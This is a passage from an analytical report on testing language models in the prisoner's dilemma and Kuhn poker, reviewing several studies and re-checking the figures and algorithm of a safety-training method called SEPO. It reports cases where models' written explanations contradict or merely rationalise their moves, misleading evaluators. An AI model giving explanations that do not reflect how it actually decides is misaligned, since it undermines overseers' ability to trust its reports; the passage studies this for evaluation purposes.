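The independent learner's score of −2.14 against M-FOS is below both the mutual defection payoff of −2 and the mutual cooperation payoff of −1. A victim of ordinary extortion falls below only −1, as does a learner whose partner always defects. To distinguish exploitation from mutual defection, the evaluator also needs the agent's own score, which is well above −1 when M-FOS exploits a learner but only −2 when both players always defect.

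The evaluator should test the agent against more than one kind of learner, since the PPO version of M-FOS exploited independent learners but not LOLA. The evaluator should also repeat the test from several starting strategies. An agent that comes out ahead from nearly all of them probably has a systematic advantage over the learner. If it comes out ahead from some and behind from others, the results may only reflect the sensitivity to starting points that Fujimoto and Kaneko found.

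## How language models play the two games

A language model's training data usually includes material about both games, and the model can generate explanations of its moves, which an evaluator can compare with the moves themselves. The experiments below did this in several ways, mostly with models released between 2023 and 2025, so we can learn more from them about testing methods than about the newest systems.

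### Evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, entered language models in tournaments like Axelrod's. Most tournaments had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a random player and a "Bayesian" program, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is most likely using and responds to that one. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and then strategies that scored well gained copies while those that scored badly lost them.

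The prompt told the models to maximise their total score. It gave them the payoffs, the moves so far and the probability that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. By the earlier thresholds, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation at 10% or 25%, but even grim trigger cannot at 75%.

The models cooperated in these shares of their moves:

| Model | Released | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
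|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 2023 | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 2024 | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 2024 | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2025 | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Both Gemini models cooperated less when matches were likely to be short, and neither OpenAI model did. This suggests that the two developers' models differ in a way that persisted across generations. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is nearly a year newer than GPT-4o mini, and the two ran with different randomness settings.

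In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. Defecting made sense for Gemini, which was told to maximise its score, because always defecting against tit-for-tat earns an expected 5.33 points in a match in this tournament, compared with 4 for cooperating. But the winners then had only each other to play. Two players who open with defection and respond to it by defecting get 1 point each per round, a third of what each of two copies of GPT-4o mini would have earned playing each other.

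Over the whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that such close scores led to such different outcomes. The likely reason is that GPT-4o mini's average covers only the early phases, when it could still score against cooperators, while Gemini's also includes the later phases of mutual defection.

In the 25% tournament with the two newer models, every strategy kept the same number of copies. Rounding explains much of this stability, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a natural balance between cooperation and exploitation. A strategy with two copies gets 2 × (its score ÷ the average score)² copies in the next phase, rounded to a whole number, so it keeps exactly two if its score is between 87% and 112% of the average. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so a change from two copies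 to three is weak evidence that a strategy is better.

In the 10% tournament, the Bayesian program finished with seven copies, GPT-4o mini with three and Gemini with two. The two models ranked sixth and seventh out of twelve strategies by average score. They played competently, but these results don't suggest that they found a better way to play than the classic programs.

### How ruthless and how forgiving

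Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured each model's four probabilities of cooperating. They repeated this in a final tournament, with a 10% chance of ending, between the Bayesian program, the random player and three language models. The third model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

The last two columns below, which are not from the paper, show how often a player with these probabilities would cooperate over a long match against an opponent that always cooperates and against one that always defects. The formulas are p₃/(1 − p₁ + p₃) and p₄/(1 − p₂ + p₄), respectively, by the same reasoning as for Press and Dyson's extortioner.

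| Model and field | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, classic strategies | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 98% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, classic strategies | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly models | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 99% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly models | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 95% | 14% |
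| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly models | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 98% | 51% |

The numbers for long matches fit a milder description of Gemini than the one given by Payne and Alloui-Cros, who call it ruthless and say that it exploited cooperative opponents. Gemini broke off mutual cooperation less than 1% of the time but was slow to return to it after any defection, which is closer to grim trigger than to extortion. With Gemini's values for p₂ and p₃ in the classic field, an exact extortioner would have a p₁ of about 0.49, not Gemini's 0.99.

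The classic field included neither an unconditional cooperator nor a constant defector, the two opponents that best show whether an agent exploits others or is exploited itself. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini was nearly an unconditional cooperator and Gemini defected against it almost every time, which is the clearest case of exploitation in the study.

Claude 3 Haiku looks the easiest to exploit. With these probabilities, it would cooperate in about half of all rounds against an opponent that never cooperates, and would fall behind by 2.6 points a round. Claude finished the tournament with five copies, ahead of GPT-4o mini with three, but the field included no such opponent, so the result does not show how Claude would have done against one.

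These long-run figures are rough because the models could see up to 20 earlier moves and their probabilities changed with their opponents. In another 10% tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the field at every phase. Gemini's chance of cooperating after being exploited rose from 3% to 11%.

### The reasons the models gave

The models wrote 31,949 short explanations, one before each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of them by whether they mentioned the length of the match and whether they considered the opponent's strategy. One of the two classifiers, Claude 3 Haiku, had also been a player.

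Gemini mentioned the length of the match more often than the OpenAI models did. The size of the difference is uncertain because one summary gives 95% for Gemini and 76% for the OpenAI models, while the breakdown by tournament gives overall rates of 70% and 58%. In the 75% tournament, where match length mattered most, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 sorted explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10.

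Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' explanations helped produce the moves and were not just added to them. Their best evidence comes from mistakes. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it expected about four rounds, when the true average is 1.33, and decided to cooperate. Among the sorted explanations from that tournament, this was the only one in which Gemini mentioned the match's length and still cooperated. In a different tournament, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated throughout, although its opponent had just defected, and it cooperated again. In both cases, the move fits the mistaken explanation better than the facts.

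But a model inclined to cooperate might also write whatever supports cooperating. GPT-4o mini once correctly noted the 75% chance that the match would end, but still cooperated, writing that this could build trust. Changing the written reasoning and seeing whether the move changes too would provide stronger evidence. Merrill and Srivastava did something similar when they cut off a model's reasoning at different sentences and let it continue.

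A model's explanation of its move can be convincing but misleading. In one match, Gemini wrote that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, predicted that the opponent would defect next, and defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros present this as an example of reasoning. But Gemini also wrote that defecting would score more whatever the opponent did, so it would have made the same move without the prediction.

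GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed a plainer gap between prediction and action. Kingston and colleagues report that Akata and co-authors (2025) found it could predict an opponent's alternating moves in a simple game but failed to act on the prediction.

The dilemma is a poor game for studying this gap. If the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's, defecting is best whatever the model believes, so its move is no evidence of its belief. In Kuhn poker, the best move often depends on what the player thinks the opponent holds. For example, a player with a Queen should call a bet if the probability that the opponent holds the Jack is above 1/4. A model that puts this probability at 50% and then folds has acted against its own estimate.

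### Scoring each decision in Kuhn poker

Kingston and colleagues looked for such contradictions in three open models from 2024: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 13B and Mistral NeMo 12B. Each model played ten runs of 1,000 hands against each of four opponents. One opponent bet at every opportunity, one had learned by playing against itself, one followed the CFR+ reference strategy, and one calculated best responses to that strategy. In the main tests, the models had no memory of earlier hands and always played their most probable move.

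At every decision, Kingston and colleagues first asked the model for a move. Then, in a separate request that did not show the move, they asked how likely the opponent was to hold each possible card. They compared the stated probabilities with the correct ones for an opponent using the reference strategy. They also checked whether the move was the best one given the stated probabilities. A player in Kuhn poker always has two moves, and normally one is better, so choosing at random would pass this check half the time.

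| Result in Kuhn poker | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that fit the stated belief (chance: 50%) | 63% | 52% | 67% |
| Moves that fit the correct belief (chance: 50%) | 52% | 57% | 48% |
| Distance of the stated belief from the correct one (0 = identical, 1 = no overlap) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Moves within 0.01 units of the best | 78% | 83% | 80% |

Qwen and Mistral acted on their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, though about a third of their moves contradicted those beliefs. Their moves fitted the stated beliefs better than they fitted the correct probabilities, so the stated beliefs carry some information about how the models play.

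OLMo's 52% is meaningless because it made the same move in every situation. That move must have been to pass, since the published counts include 11,132 second decisions for OLMo, and a player gets a second decision only after passing first. OLMo therefore folded to every bet, even with a King, and the opponent that always bet won one unit from it in every hand.

Yet OLMo has the highest score in the last row of the table. Against an equilibrium opponent, passing is at least as good as betting in nine of the game's twelve information sets, and the exceptions all involve a King. OLMo plays like the Folder, the test player which loses one unit per hand to a best response. The easiest player to exploit can therefore score highest on a measure that counts good moves one at a time.

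Qwen's stated beliefs barely changed in response to its opponents' betting. At its second decisions, they were 0.50 away from the correct probabilities, as far as if it had learned nothing since its first. The number of second decisions is consistent with Qwen opening with a pass only when it held a Jack. If a player with a Jack passes and an equilibrium opponent bets, the opponent must have the King, because it never bets a Queen there. Qwen apparently still treated the Queen and the King as equally likely. If it passed only with a Jack, it would also have opened by betting every Queen, which is a clear mistake.

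Kingston and colleagues write that an agent that stuck to the probabilities from the deal would have stated more accurate beliefs than any of the three models. The baseline they used is stronger than that agent, because when the model plays second, the baseline starts with the correct probabilities after the opponent's first move. Those probabilities already include most of the updating a second player ever has to do in Kuhn poker, so the comparison makes the models look worse than the description implies.

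Near-ties between moves are another difficulty, because where betting and passing earn the same at equilibrium, tiny errors in the computed reference make one of them look slightly better. When Kingston and colleagues counted moves within 0.01 units of each other as equally good, Qwen's agreement with its stated beliefs rose from 63% to 78%. The chance level also rose, from 50% to 65%, so the margin over chance stayed at 13 percentage points. The margin is therefore more informative than the raw percentage.

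The request for beliefs also included an instruction to assume an opponent that can't be exploited, whereas the request for a move described no opponent. A model might have assumed a different opponent each time and answered consistently with each assumption. Kingston and colleagues name this as the main alternative explanation and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

### A new prompt changes which model ignores its cards

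OLMo's constant passing depended on the prompts. With an earlier version, Mistral made the same move in every situation in Kuhn poker, while OLMo did so in at most 37% of its decisions against any opponent. With the newer prompts, OLMo played the same move throughout and Mistral did not. Which model an evaluator reported as ignoring its cards would therefore have depended on the version used.

Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the two moves changed Mistral's choice in three of the nine situations compared and Qwen's in one of ten, but never changed OLMo's. Rescaling the payoffs, which doesn't affect the best play, shifted Qwen's move probabilities by 0.12 on average but left the other two models' play unchanged.

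Adding a little randomness to the models' choices reduced the share of OLMo's decisions made without regard to its situation from 100% to zero. This doesn't prove that OLMo had begun to use its cards, because the measure counts a model as ignoring a group of situations only if it makes the same move in all of them. A few random departures over thousands of hands could be enough to bring the figure to zero.

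Giving the models a transcript of recent hands had a similar effect on OLMo, whose share of decisions with a constant move fell to 29%. Kingston and colleagues point out that any longer prompt might have done this, and they did not test one filled with irrelevant text.

Models with a memory showed no clear signs of learning about their opponents over 2,000 hands, but the measure of learning would barely detect a model that learned quickly, because it compares the first thousand hands with the second thousand. A program that counts an opponent's moves and responds to them served as a check on the measure. Against the opponent that always bets, the program's winnings rose from 0.14 units per hand in the first hundred hands to 0.34 afterwards, about what a best response earns, yet the measure showed an improvement of only 0.04.

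### What the models represent internally

A model may contain better information than its output shows. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with three open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Alibaba's Qwen3 32B (2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B (2025). One game was an enlarged Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three betting rounds. The others were a social guessing game and simple repeated games with two moves.

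Sobotka and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a hidden fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In the poker game, the probe predicted an opponent's card from the activations just before the model chose its move. When the researchers asked the model directly, its answers were less accurate than the probe's predictions in the poker game and in three of the four other tasks.

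This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on many games labelled with the right answers, while the model had to answer without that help. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but doesn't show that the model can use it. Sobotka and colleagues therefore define an internal belief as whatever a linear probe can recover, and they don't claim this is a belief in the everyday sense.

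The internal beliefs also became less reliable as a hand went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in these beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule requires after an opponent's move. The two were well correlated at first, but by the third turn of the poker game the correlation had fallen to less than half its starting value. A test that stops after one or two moves would miss this decline.

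To test whether the information affects the models' choices, Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations during play. In poker, they shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with stronger opposing cards, then checked whether the model's moves became more like those it makes when its opponents actually hold such cards. A similar intervention in the repeated games moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was about 50%, which is chance.

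A weak effect could mean that the model doesn't use what it represents. It could also mean that the researchers pushed the model's activations in the wrong direction, since the pattern that best predicts a card may not be the one that influences the move.

Another of their results, from the repeated two-move games rather than poker, avoids this problem. The opponent chose its moves with fixed probabilities, which the model had to infer from past rounds. Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by best responding to the belief that the probe recovered. In about 95% of games, this was more than the model actually earned. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

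When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the models' internal beliefs into the prompt, the models' moves changed considerably, but their earnings didn't reliably improve. Probes need access to a model's activations, so outside evaluators can't use them on models that developers offer only as an online service.

### Training and solver tools

Training can greatly improve a model's results in Kuhn poker. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. They first had it imitate about 5,000 examples of expert play with written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, in one version with rewards for winning and in another with rewards based on how a CFR solver rated each move. The table shows the model's net chips over 100 hands, half of them in each seat:

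| Qwen2.5 7B | Against CFR+ | Against GPT-4.1 mini | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −36 | −41 | −43 |
| Imitation, then rewards for winning | −14 | +22 | +10 |
| Imitation, then solver's ratings | −2 | +21 | +11 |

GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini are OpenAI models from 2025, and neither was trained specifically for poker in this experiment. The improvement over the untrained model is too large to be luck, but 100 hands are too few to show which of the two trained versions plays better. With an ante and bet of one chip each, luck typically moves the total over 100 independent hands by about 13 chips. Dai and colleagues replayed the same deals with the seats switched, which removes only part of that luck.

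The untrained model's loss to CFR+ is also somewhat suspect. By direct calculation, even the worst possible strategy loses no more than 0.42 units per hand to an equilibrium player, averaged over both seats. A loss of 0.36 would mean the model made nearly every available mistake. Unless the stakes were larger than usual, bad luck probably accounts for part of the loss.

Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini grade the models' written reasoning in Leduc Hold'em from 0 to 2. After imitation and training on the solver's ratings, Qwen's score for using sound poker principles rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its score for getting the facts right, such as the strength of its hand, rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The trained model explained itself much more like an expert but still misjudged its position, so an evaluator who went by the style of its explanations would have overestimated it.

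Their final system, ToolPoker, lets the model consult a poker solver before it moves. They tested it on Leduc Hold'em and limit Texas Hold'em. In Leduc it lost only 3 chips to CFR+ over 100 hands, and its explanations received nearly perfect marks. But the solver supplied both the moves and the figures in the explanations, so the result shows that the model can use a solver well, but not how it would behave in a negotiation, for which no solver exists.

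### Knowing, saying and doing

How well a model's statements match its moves depends on when an evaluator asks for the statements. Dai and colleagues judged reasoning that came just before the move in the same answer. The models' average consistency scores in Leduc poker ranged from 1.53 to 1.87 out of 2. Some reasoning still contradicted the move, as when a small Qwen model concluded that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. Kingston and colleagues asked for the model's belief separately, and agreement between belief and move in Kuhn poker was at most 17 percentage points above chance.

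Asking a model to explain its move in the same answer is not clearly better or worse than asking for its belief in a separate question. An explanation in the same answer can shape the move, but the model can also write it to suit a move it was going to make anyway. The model can't tailor its belief to the move in this way when it answers a separate question, but it may interpret that question differently from the one that asked for its move.

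Moves alone are just as ambiguous. OLMo's betting in the main test had nothing to do with its cards, and it had played differently with the earlier prompts. Yet it never bluffed in the main test, so an evaluator who counted bluffs would have given it a perfect record. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves when matches were about to end. It may have preferred to cooperate even though defecting would earn more, or it may have failed to work that out. Its remarks about building trust fit either explanation.

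The difference matters for safety because cooperation based on a preference might survive if the model got better at calculating, while cooperation based on a miscalculation would not. An evaluator could give GPT-4o mini the exact expected payoff of each choice and see whether it still cooperates. In Kuhn poker, the evaluator could give the model a Queen facing a bet, and tell it first that the opponent never bluffs, then that the opponent bluffs with every Jack. The model's stated probability that the opponent holds a Jack should rise from 0 to 1/2, and its move should change from a fold to a call. If the probability changes but the move does not, the model isn't using that probability to choose its move. Repeating the test with different wordings would show whether the result depends on the prompt.

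Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used open-source games, in which players submit programs instead of choosing each move. An evaluator can read such a program and run it against any opponent, instead of inferring the strategy from a few matches. But the program may not show how the model would behave when making the moves itself, since writing a strategy and following one are different tasks.

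## Training a language model for strategic safety: a case examined

Developers can use scores like these to train models as well as test them. Arumugam and colleagues did this with Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), a method that rewards a language model for its payoff and penalises it for strategic failures. They trained two small open models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, on five games: the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kuhn poker, an auction and two forms of negotiation.

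The prisoner's dilemma and Kuhn poker are simple enough that a reader can check many of the published numbers by hand. The checks below are this report's own calculations, and several contradict the paper's conclusions.

### What the training rewards

SEPO's reward is

payoff − λ₁ × pool advantage − λ₂ × collusion − λ₃ × external cost

Pool advantage is the average edge that hostile opponents gain over the model. Collusion is how often the model joins in harmful coordination with a partner that invites it. In the dilemma, external cost is how far the two players' joint payoff falls short of the best possible. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 2.4, 1.0 and 1.8 in the dilemma, and 1.5, 0 and 0 in Kuhn poker.

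The model meets a different pool of opponents for each purpose:

| Used to measure | Dilemma | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a "mixed" player | Approximate equilibrium, a tight player, a loose player |
| Pool advantage | Always-defect, "AltD" | Approximate equilibrium, a player who always bets |
| Collusion | Always-cooperate | None |

Arumugam and colleagues write that each strategy belongs to exactly one pool, and that putting one in two pools would be a bug that cancels the safety signal. However, they list the equilibrium player in two of the Kuhn poker pools. The overlap probably does no harm, because in a zero-sum game the same moves raise the model's payoff and lower its opponent's advantage.

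A bigger worry is that the penalty for pool advantage might train the model to defect from the first round. The next table compares the rewards of always-defect and tit-for-tat before the collusion penalty is applied. It assumes that the mixed player cooperates at random half the time, that generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three, and that always-defect is the only hostile opponent.

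| | Payoff | Penalty for pool advantage | Penalty for external cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.79 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| Always defect | 2.17 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.23 |

Always-defect scores slightly higher than tit-for-tat before the collusion penalty, so the ranking depends on how that penalty is calculated. Arumugam and colleagues describe the partners in the collusion pool as revealing "greedy tendencies" but give no formula for the penalty. If it is the share of rounds in which the model defects against an unconditional cooperator, always-defect loses a full point and tit-for-tat loses nothing. The objective then favours tit-for-tat, but only because the "collusion" penalty measures exploitation of a cooperator.

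### Imitation, then reinforcement

The models first learned to imitate examples of play. Simple programs generated about 8,000 examples for most of the games, along with short explanations built from templates. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, 33% of the examples came from tit-for-tat, 27% from always-defect and 22% from grim trigger. In Kuhn poker, 45% came from an approximate equilibrium strategy.

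The second stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model plays extra matches against the hostile and collusive opponents, and the program calculates the penalty from the results.
2. The model plays several matches, called rollouts, against one opponent from the payoff pool.
3. For each round, the program subtracts the penalty from the payoff in every rollout. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread.
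4. Moves with a positive result become more likely, and moves with a negative result become less likely.

A further term discourages the model from drifting too far from its behaviour after imitation.

### Results in the dilemma

| | Payoff per round | Pool advantage | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 2.741 | 0.703 | +0.761 |
| Gemma after imitation | 2.719 | 0.828 | +0.455 |
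| Gemma after SEPO | 2.745 | 0.703 | +0.772 |
| Qwen before training | 1.641 | 5.000 | −13.109 |
| Qwen after imitation | 1.773 | 3.125 | −7.894 |
| Qwen after SEPO | 2.379 | 1.250 | −1.847 |

The safety score is the reward formula applied to the finished model. Higher is better, while a lower pool advantage is better.

The pool advantages are easier to understand as numbers of moves. Each cooperative move gives a constant defector a 5-point lead, so a model that cooperates k times in eight rounds falls behind by 5k/8 points per round:

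| Times the model cooperates with a defector | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per round | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 | 0.625 |

Qwen's three scores exactly match eight cooperative moves before training, five after imitation, and then two after reinforcement. Before training, it never responded to defection.

The paper's text and table give different results for Gemma. In discussing the dilemma, Arumugam and colleagues report a pool advantage of 0.625 at every stage, with safety scores of −0.297 before training and −0.048 after imitation. By these scores, imitation improved Gemma's safety, but in the table, safety fell after imitation.

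They also conclude that Gemma did not approach tit-for-tat, but 0.625 is exactly tit-for-tat's score against a constant defector. Gemma's payoff of 2.745 is also consistent with tit-for-tat. If Gemma cooperated steadily with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and grim trigger, it earned 3 points a round from each, which leaves about 2 points a round from the mixed player. Gemma apparently already played something close to tit-for-tat or grim trigger before any training. SEPO could have lowered Gemma's pool advantage further only by teaching it to defect first.

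The two models' safety scores are also not comparable. The stated weights reproduce Gemma's scores to within about 0.01 if the collusion penalty is zero. They do not reproduce Qwen's three scores, which can be matched exactly with weights of 2.88 for pool advantage and 2.4 for external cost. Under the stated weights, Qwen's scores would be −10.62, −6.23 and −1.09, a nearly tenfold improvement rather than the sevenfold one that Arumugam and colleagues report. Neither ratio means much, because the score's zero point depends on the weights.

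The two models may also have faced different hostile opponents. "AltD" presumably alternates between cooperation and defection, so it can gain at most 2.5 points a round, and the average for the pool could not exceed 3.75. Qwen's 5.000 is possible only if every hostile opponent defected in every round. Qwen's payoff before training is also puzzling. A model that always cooperated would earn 3 points from each of the three reciprocal strategies and therefore average at least 2.25 across the payoff pool, but Qwen earned 1.641. Either it cooperated with defectors while defecting against more cooperative opponents, or it played against a different pool from the published one.

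### Results in Kuhn poker

The last column applies the stated formula, which in this game is the payoff minus 1.5 times the pool advantage.

| | Payoff per hand | Pool advantage | Published safety score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | −0.256 | 0.211 | −1.398 | −0.57 |
| Gemma after imitation | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.931 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, SEPO step 75 | +0.222 | 0.000 | −0.384 | +0.22 |
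| Gemma, final | +0.249 | 0.000 | −0.379 | +0.25 |
| Qwen before training | +0.033 | 0.705 | −3.686 | −1.02 |
| Qwen after imitation | −0.113 | 0.347 | −3.142 | −0.63 |
| Qwen, SEPO step 75 | −0.267 | 0.000 | −1.709 | −0.27 |
| Qwen, final | +0.031 | 0.847 | −4.599 | −1.24 |

When the pool advantage is zero, the safety score should equal the payoff. Gemma's final score should therefore be +0.249, but the table lists −0.379. A different weight on pool advantage couldn't explain the gap, since any weight times zero is zero. The program must have subtracted something else, and the unexplained amount ranges from about 0.6 to 1.4 across the four rows with zero advantage. Both columns still rank each model's checkpoints in the same order.

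Four of the eight evaluations report an average of exactly 0.000, which would be a remarkable coincidence given that luck affects every hand. The program presumably records a negative advantage as zero, although the published formula doesn't include this step. If so, a zero means only that the hostile opponents did not come out ahead.

Arumugam and colleagues interpret the zeros as convergence to the equilibrium strategy against the opponents in their pool. The pool contains only two strategies, the same pair that failed to expose the Caller earlier. A player who bets only with a King, calls with every Queen and King, and always folds a Jack would get a perfect score from this pool. Averaged over both seats, this player breaks even with an equilibrium opponent and wins 1/3 of a unit per hand from one who always bets. Yet it would lose 1/6 of a unit per hand to the timid Nit.

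Qwen's own results are stronger evidence against convergence. At step 75, its pool advantage was zero, but it lost 0.267 units per hand to the opponents in the payoff pool. An equilibrium player who alternates seats loses nothing on average to any opponent, and one who always plays first loses at most 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, or about 0.056. Qwen played 360 hands (three opponents, 20 matches each, six hands per match). Luck typically shifts the average over that many hands by about 0.07 units, so it is unlikely to explain the loss.

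By the end of training, Qwen's pool advantage had risen to 0.847, above its level before training. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting too far, and advise developers to monitor exploitability throughout training. They chose step 75 as the best checkpoint using the same scores they report as its result. Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is, so developers who select a checkpoint this way should retest it on new hands and against new opponents.

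Gemma's results are better. After imitation, it stopped losing to the hostile pool, and reinforcement then raised its payoff from zero to about a quarter of a unit per hand. The gain is probably real, although luck could account for a good part of it. It doesn't show that Gemma plays an equilibrium strategy. Such strategies profit only when opponents make plainly bad moves, and the paper doesn't define the tight and loose players precisely enough to tell whether they make any.

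### Why a shared penalty teaches nothing

In the published algorithm, the program calculates one penalty and subtracts it from the payoff in every rollout against the same opponent. Suppose two rollouts earn 3 and 5 points in the same round:

| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 3 | 5 |
| Payoff minus a penalty of 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Difference from the group's average | −1 | +1 |
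| Payoff minus a penalty of 15 | −12 | −10 |
| Difference from the group's average | −1 | +1 |

The penalty has no effect, however large it is. If u is a rollout's payoff in the round, ū the group's average and P the shared penalty, then

(u − P) − (ū − P) = u − ū

The spread between rollouts stays the same too, so dividing by it doesn't bring the penalty back.

The program compares rollouts within one round, where the penalty is the same for all of them and so cancels. Arumugam and colleagues recognise that a shared penalty cancels when the program compares whole matches, but they claim that comparing round by round avoids the problem because payoffs vary from one round to the next. That variation doesn't prevent the cancellation, because the program never compares different rounds with each other.

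The paper's text also gives another answer, which contradicts the algorithm. It describes a separate penalty for each rollout, calculated against a newly sampled opponent, so the penalties differ and no longer cancel. An earlier passage describes the penalties as shared across rollouts.

Separate penalties would not be enough either, if the rest of the algorithm is as published. The penalties come from extra matches against hostile opponents, but the program updates the model only on its moves against the payoff pool. Suppose a hostile opponent happens to do well in the extra match for rollout A and badly in the one for rollout B. The moves in rollout A did not cause that result, so penalising them only adds noise that averages out over many training steps. To teach the model to resist hostile opponents, the program would have to update it on the moves it made against them.

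If the experiments followed the published algorithm, SEPO effectively trains the model on payoff alone, and in the dilemma it credits each move only with the payoff from its own round. Suppose two rollouts against tit-for-tat have cooperated for four rounds, and in the fifth one cooperates while the other defects. The defection earns 5 points instead of 3, so the algorithm reinforces it. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round six, but the algorithm attributes the lower payoff to the model's move in that round, not to the defection that caused the retaliation. This rule suits Kuhn poker better, because each hand is a separate game.

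The published results show no slide into constant defection. Gemma's figures come from step 25 of a planned 100, so they don't cover later training. After imitation, the models often repeat themselves, and if all rollouts make the same moves and get the same payoffs, the program has no better rollout to reinforce.

Arumugam and colleagues write in their abstract that experiments confirmed that each rollout needs a separate penalty. The experiment in their appendix instead compares whole-match with round-by-round calculation. Pool advantage was 0.33 ± 0.02 with whole-match calculation and 0.312 ± 0.011 with round-by-round calculation, a difference no larger than the stated uncertainty. They also write that 0.33 matches the untrained model, but no untrained model in their results for the dilemma scores near that.

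### What imitation did

Pool advantages from all five games show the effect of each stage. The three numbers in each cell are for the untrained model, the model after imitation, and the best SEPO checkpoint:

| Game | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.625, 0.625, 0.625 | 5.000, 3.125, 1.250 |
| Auction | 0.146, 0.000, 0.021 | 0.042, 0.250, 0.125 |
| Negotiation over one item | 0.000, 3.000, 2.000 | 1.500, 2.000, 0.000 |
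| Negotiation over several items | 0.063, 6.031, 0.141 | 0.781, 1.719, 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.211, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.705, 0.347, 0.000 |

Imitation made the models easier to exploit in five of the ten cases and harder to exploit in four. For Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, the remaining case, this table shows no change but the earlier one shows a deterioration. The harm is concentrated in negotiation, where the models became easier to exploit in all four cases. Both models became harder to exploit in Kuhn poker, although Arumugam and colleagues conclude that imitation weakens resistance to exploitation "across all games".

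They blame demonstrations that taught the models to be too accommodating. This is plausible for negotiation, where the examples include a strategy that makes concessions. In the dilemma, only 5% of the demonstrations came from an unconditional cooperator, but even this small share makes an imitator more exploitable. A model that copied the whole mixture perfectly would cooperate with a constant defector about 1.4 times in eight rounds, for a gap of about 0.9. Gemma's gap after imitation was close to this, at 0.828. The developer can therefore calculate before training how exploitable a perfect imitator would be, and remove the demonstrations that cause the problem.

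### Which conclusions hold

Qwen's play against a constant defector improved greatly, which fits a simple change in behaviour, from eight cooperative moves to two. There is also fairly strong evidence that imitation can make a negotiator much easier to exploit. In one game, Gemma's advantage went from 0.063 to 6.031, a change far larger than the reported uncertainty.

The results do not show that the penalties caused any improvement. Arumugam and colleagues claim that SEPO reaches equilibria "unreachable by reward-only RL", but they did not train a model on payoff alone for comparison. Payoff alone could have taught Qwen to retaliate, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect after the model defects, and defecting in return then earns 1 point instead of 0. A second run with all three weights at zero would test whether the penalties had any effect.

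The code could show which algorithm the experiments used. Arumugam and colleagues write in one place that they are releasing it and in another that they will release it on publication. The copy of their abstract on Wizwand, a site that lists research papers, links to an anonymised repository. No corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared by October 2026. Anyone who repeats the experiments will have to choose between two and four rollouts, since the main text and the appendix differ. They will also need more memory than the advertised 24 gigabytes, because the appendix lists 30 to 35 gigabytes for the reinforcement stage.

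### Training on winnings alone

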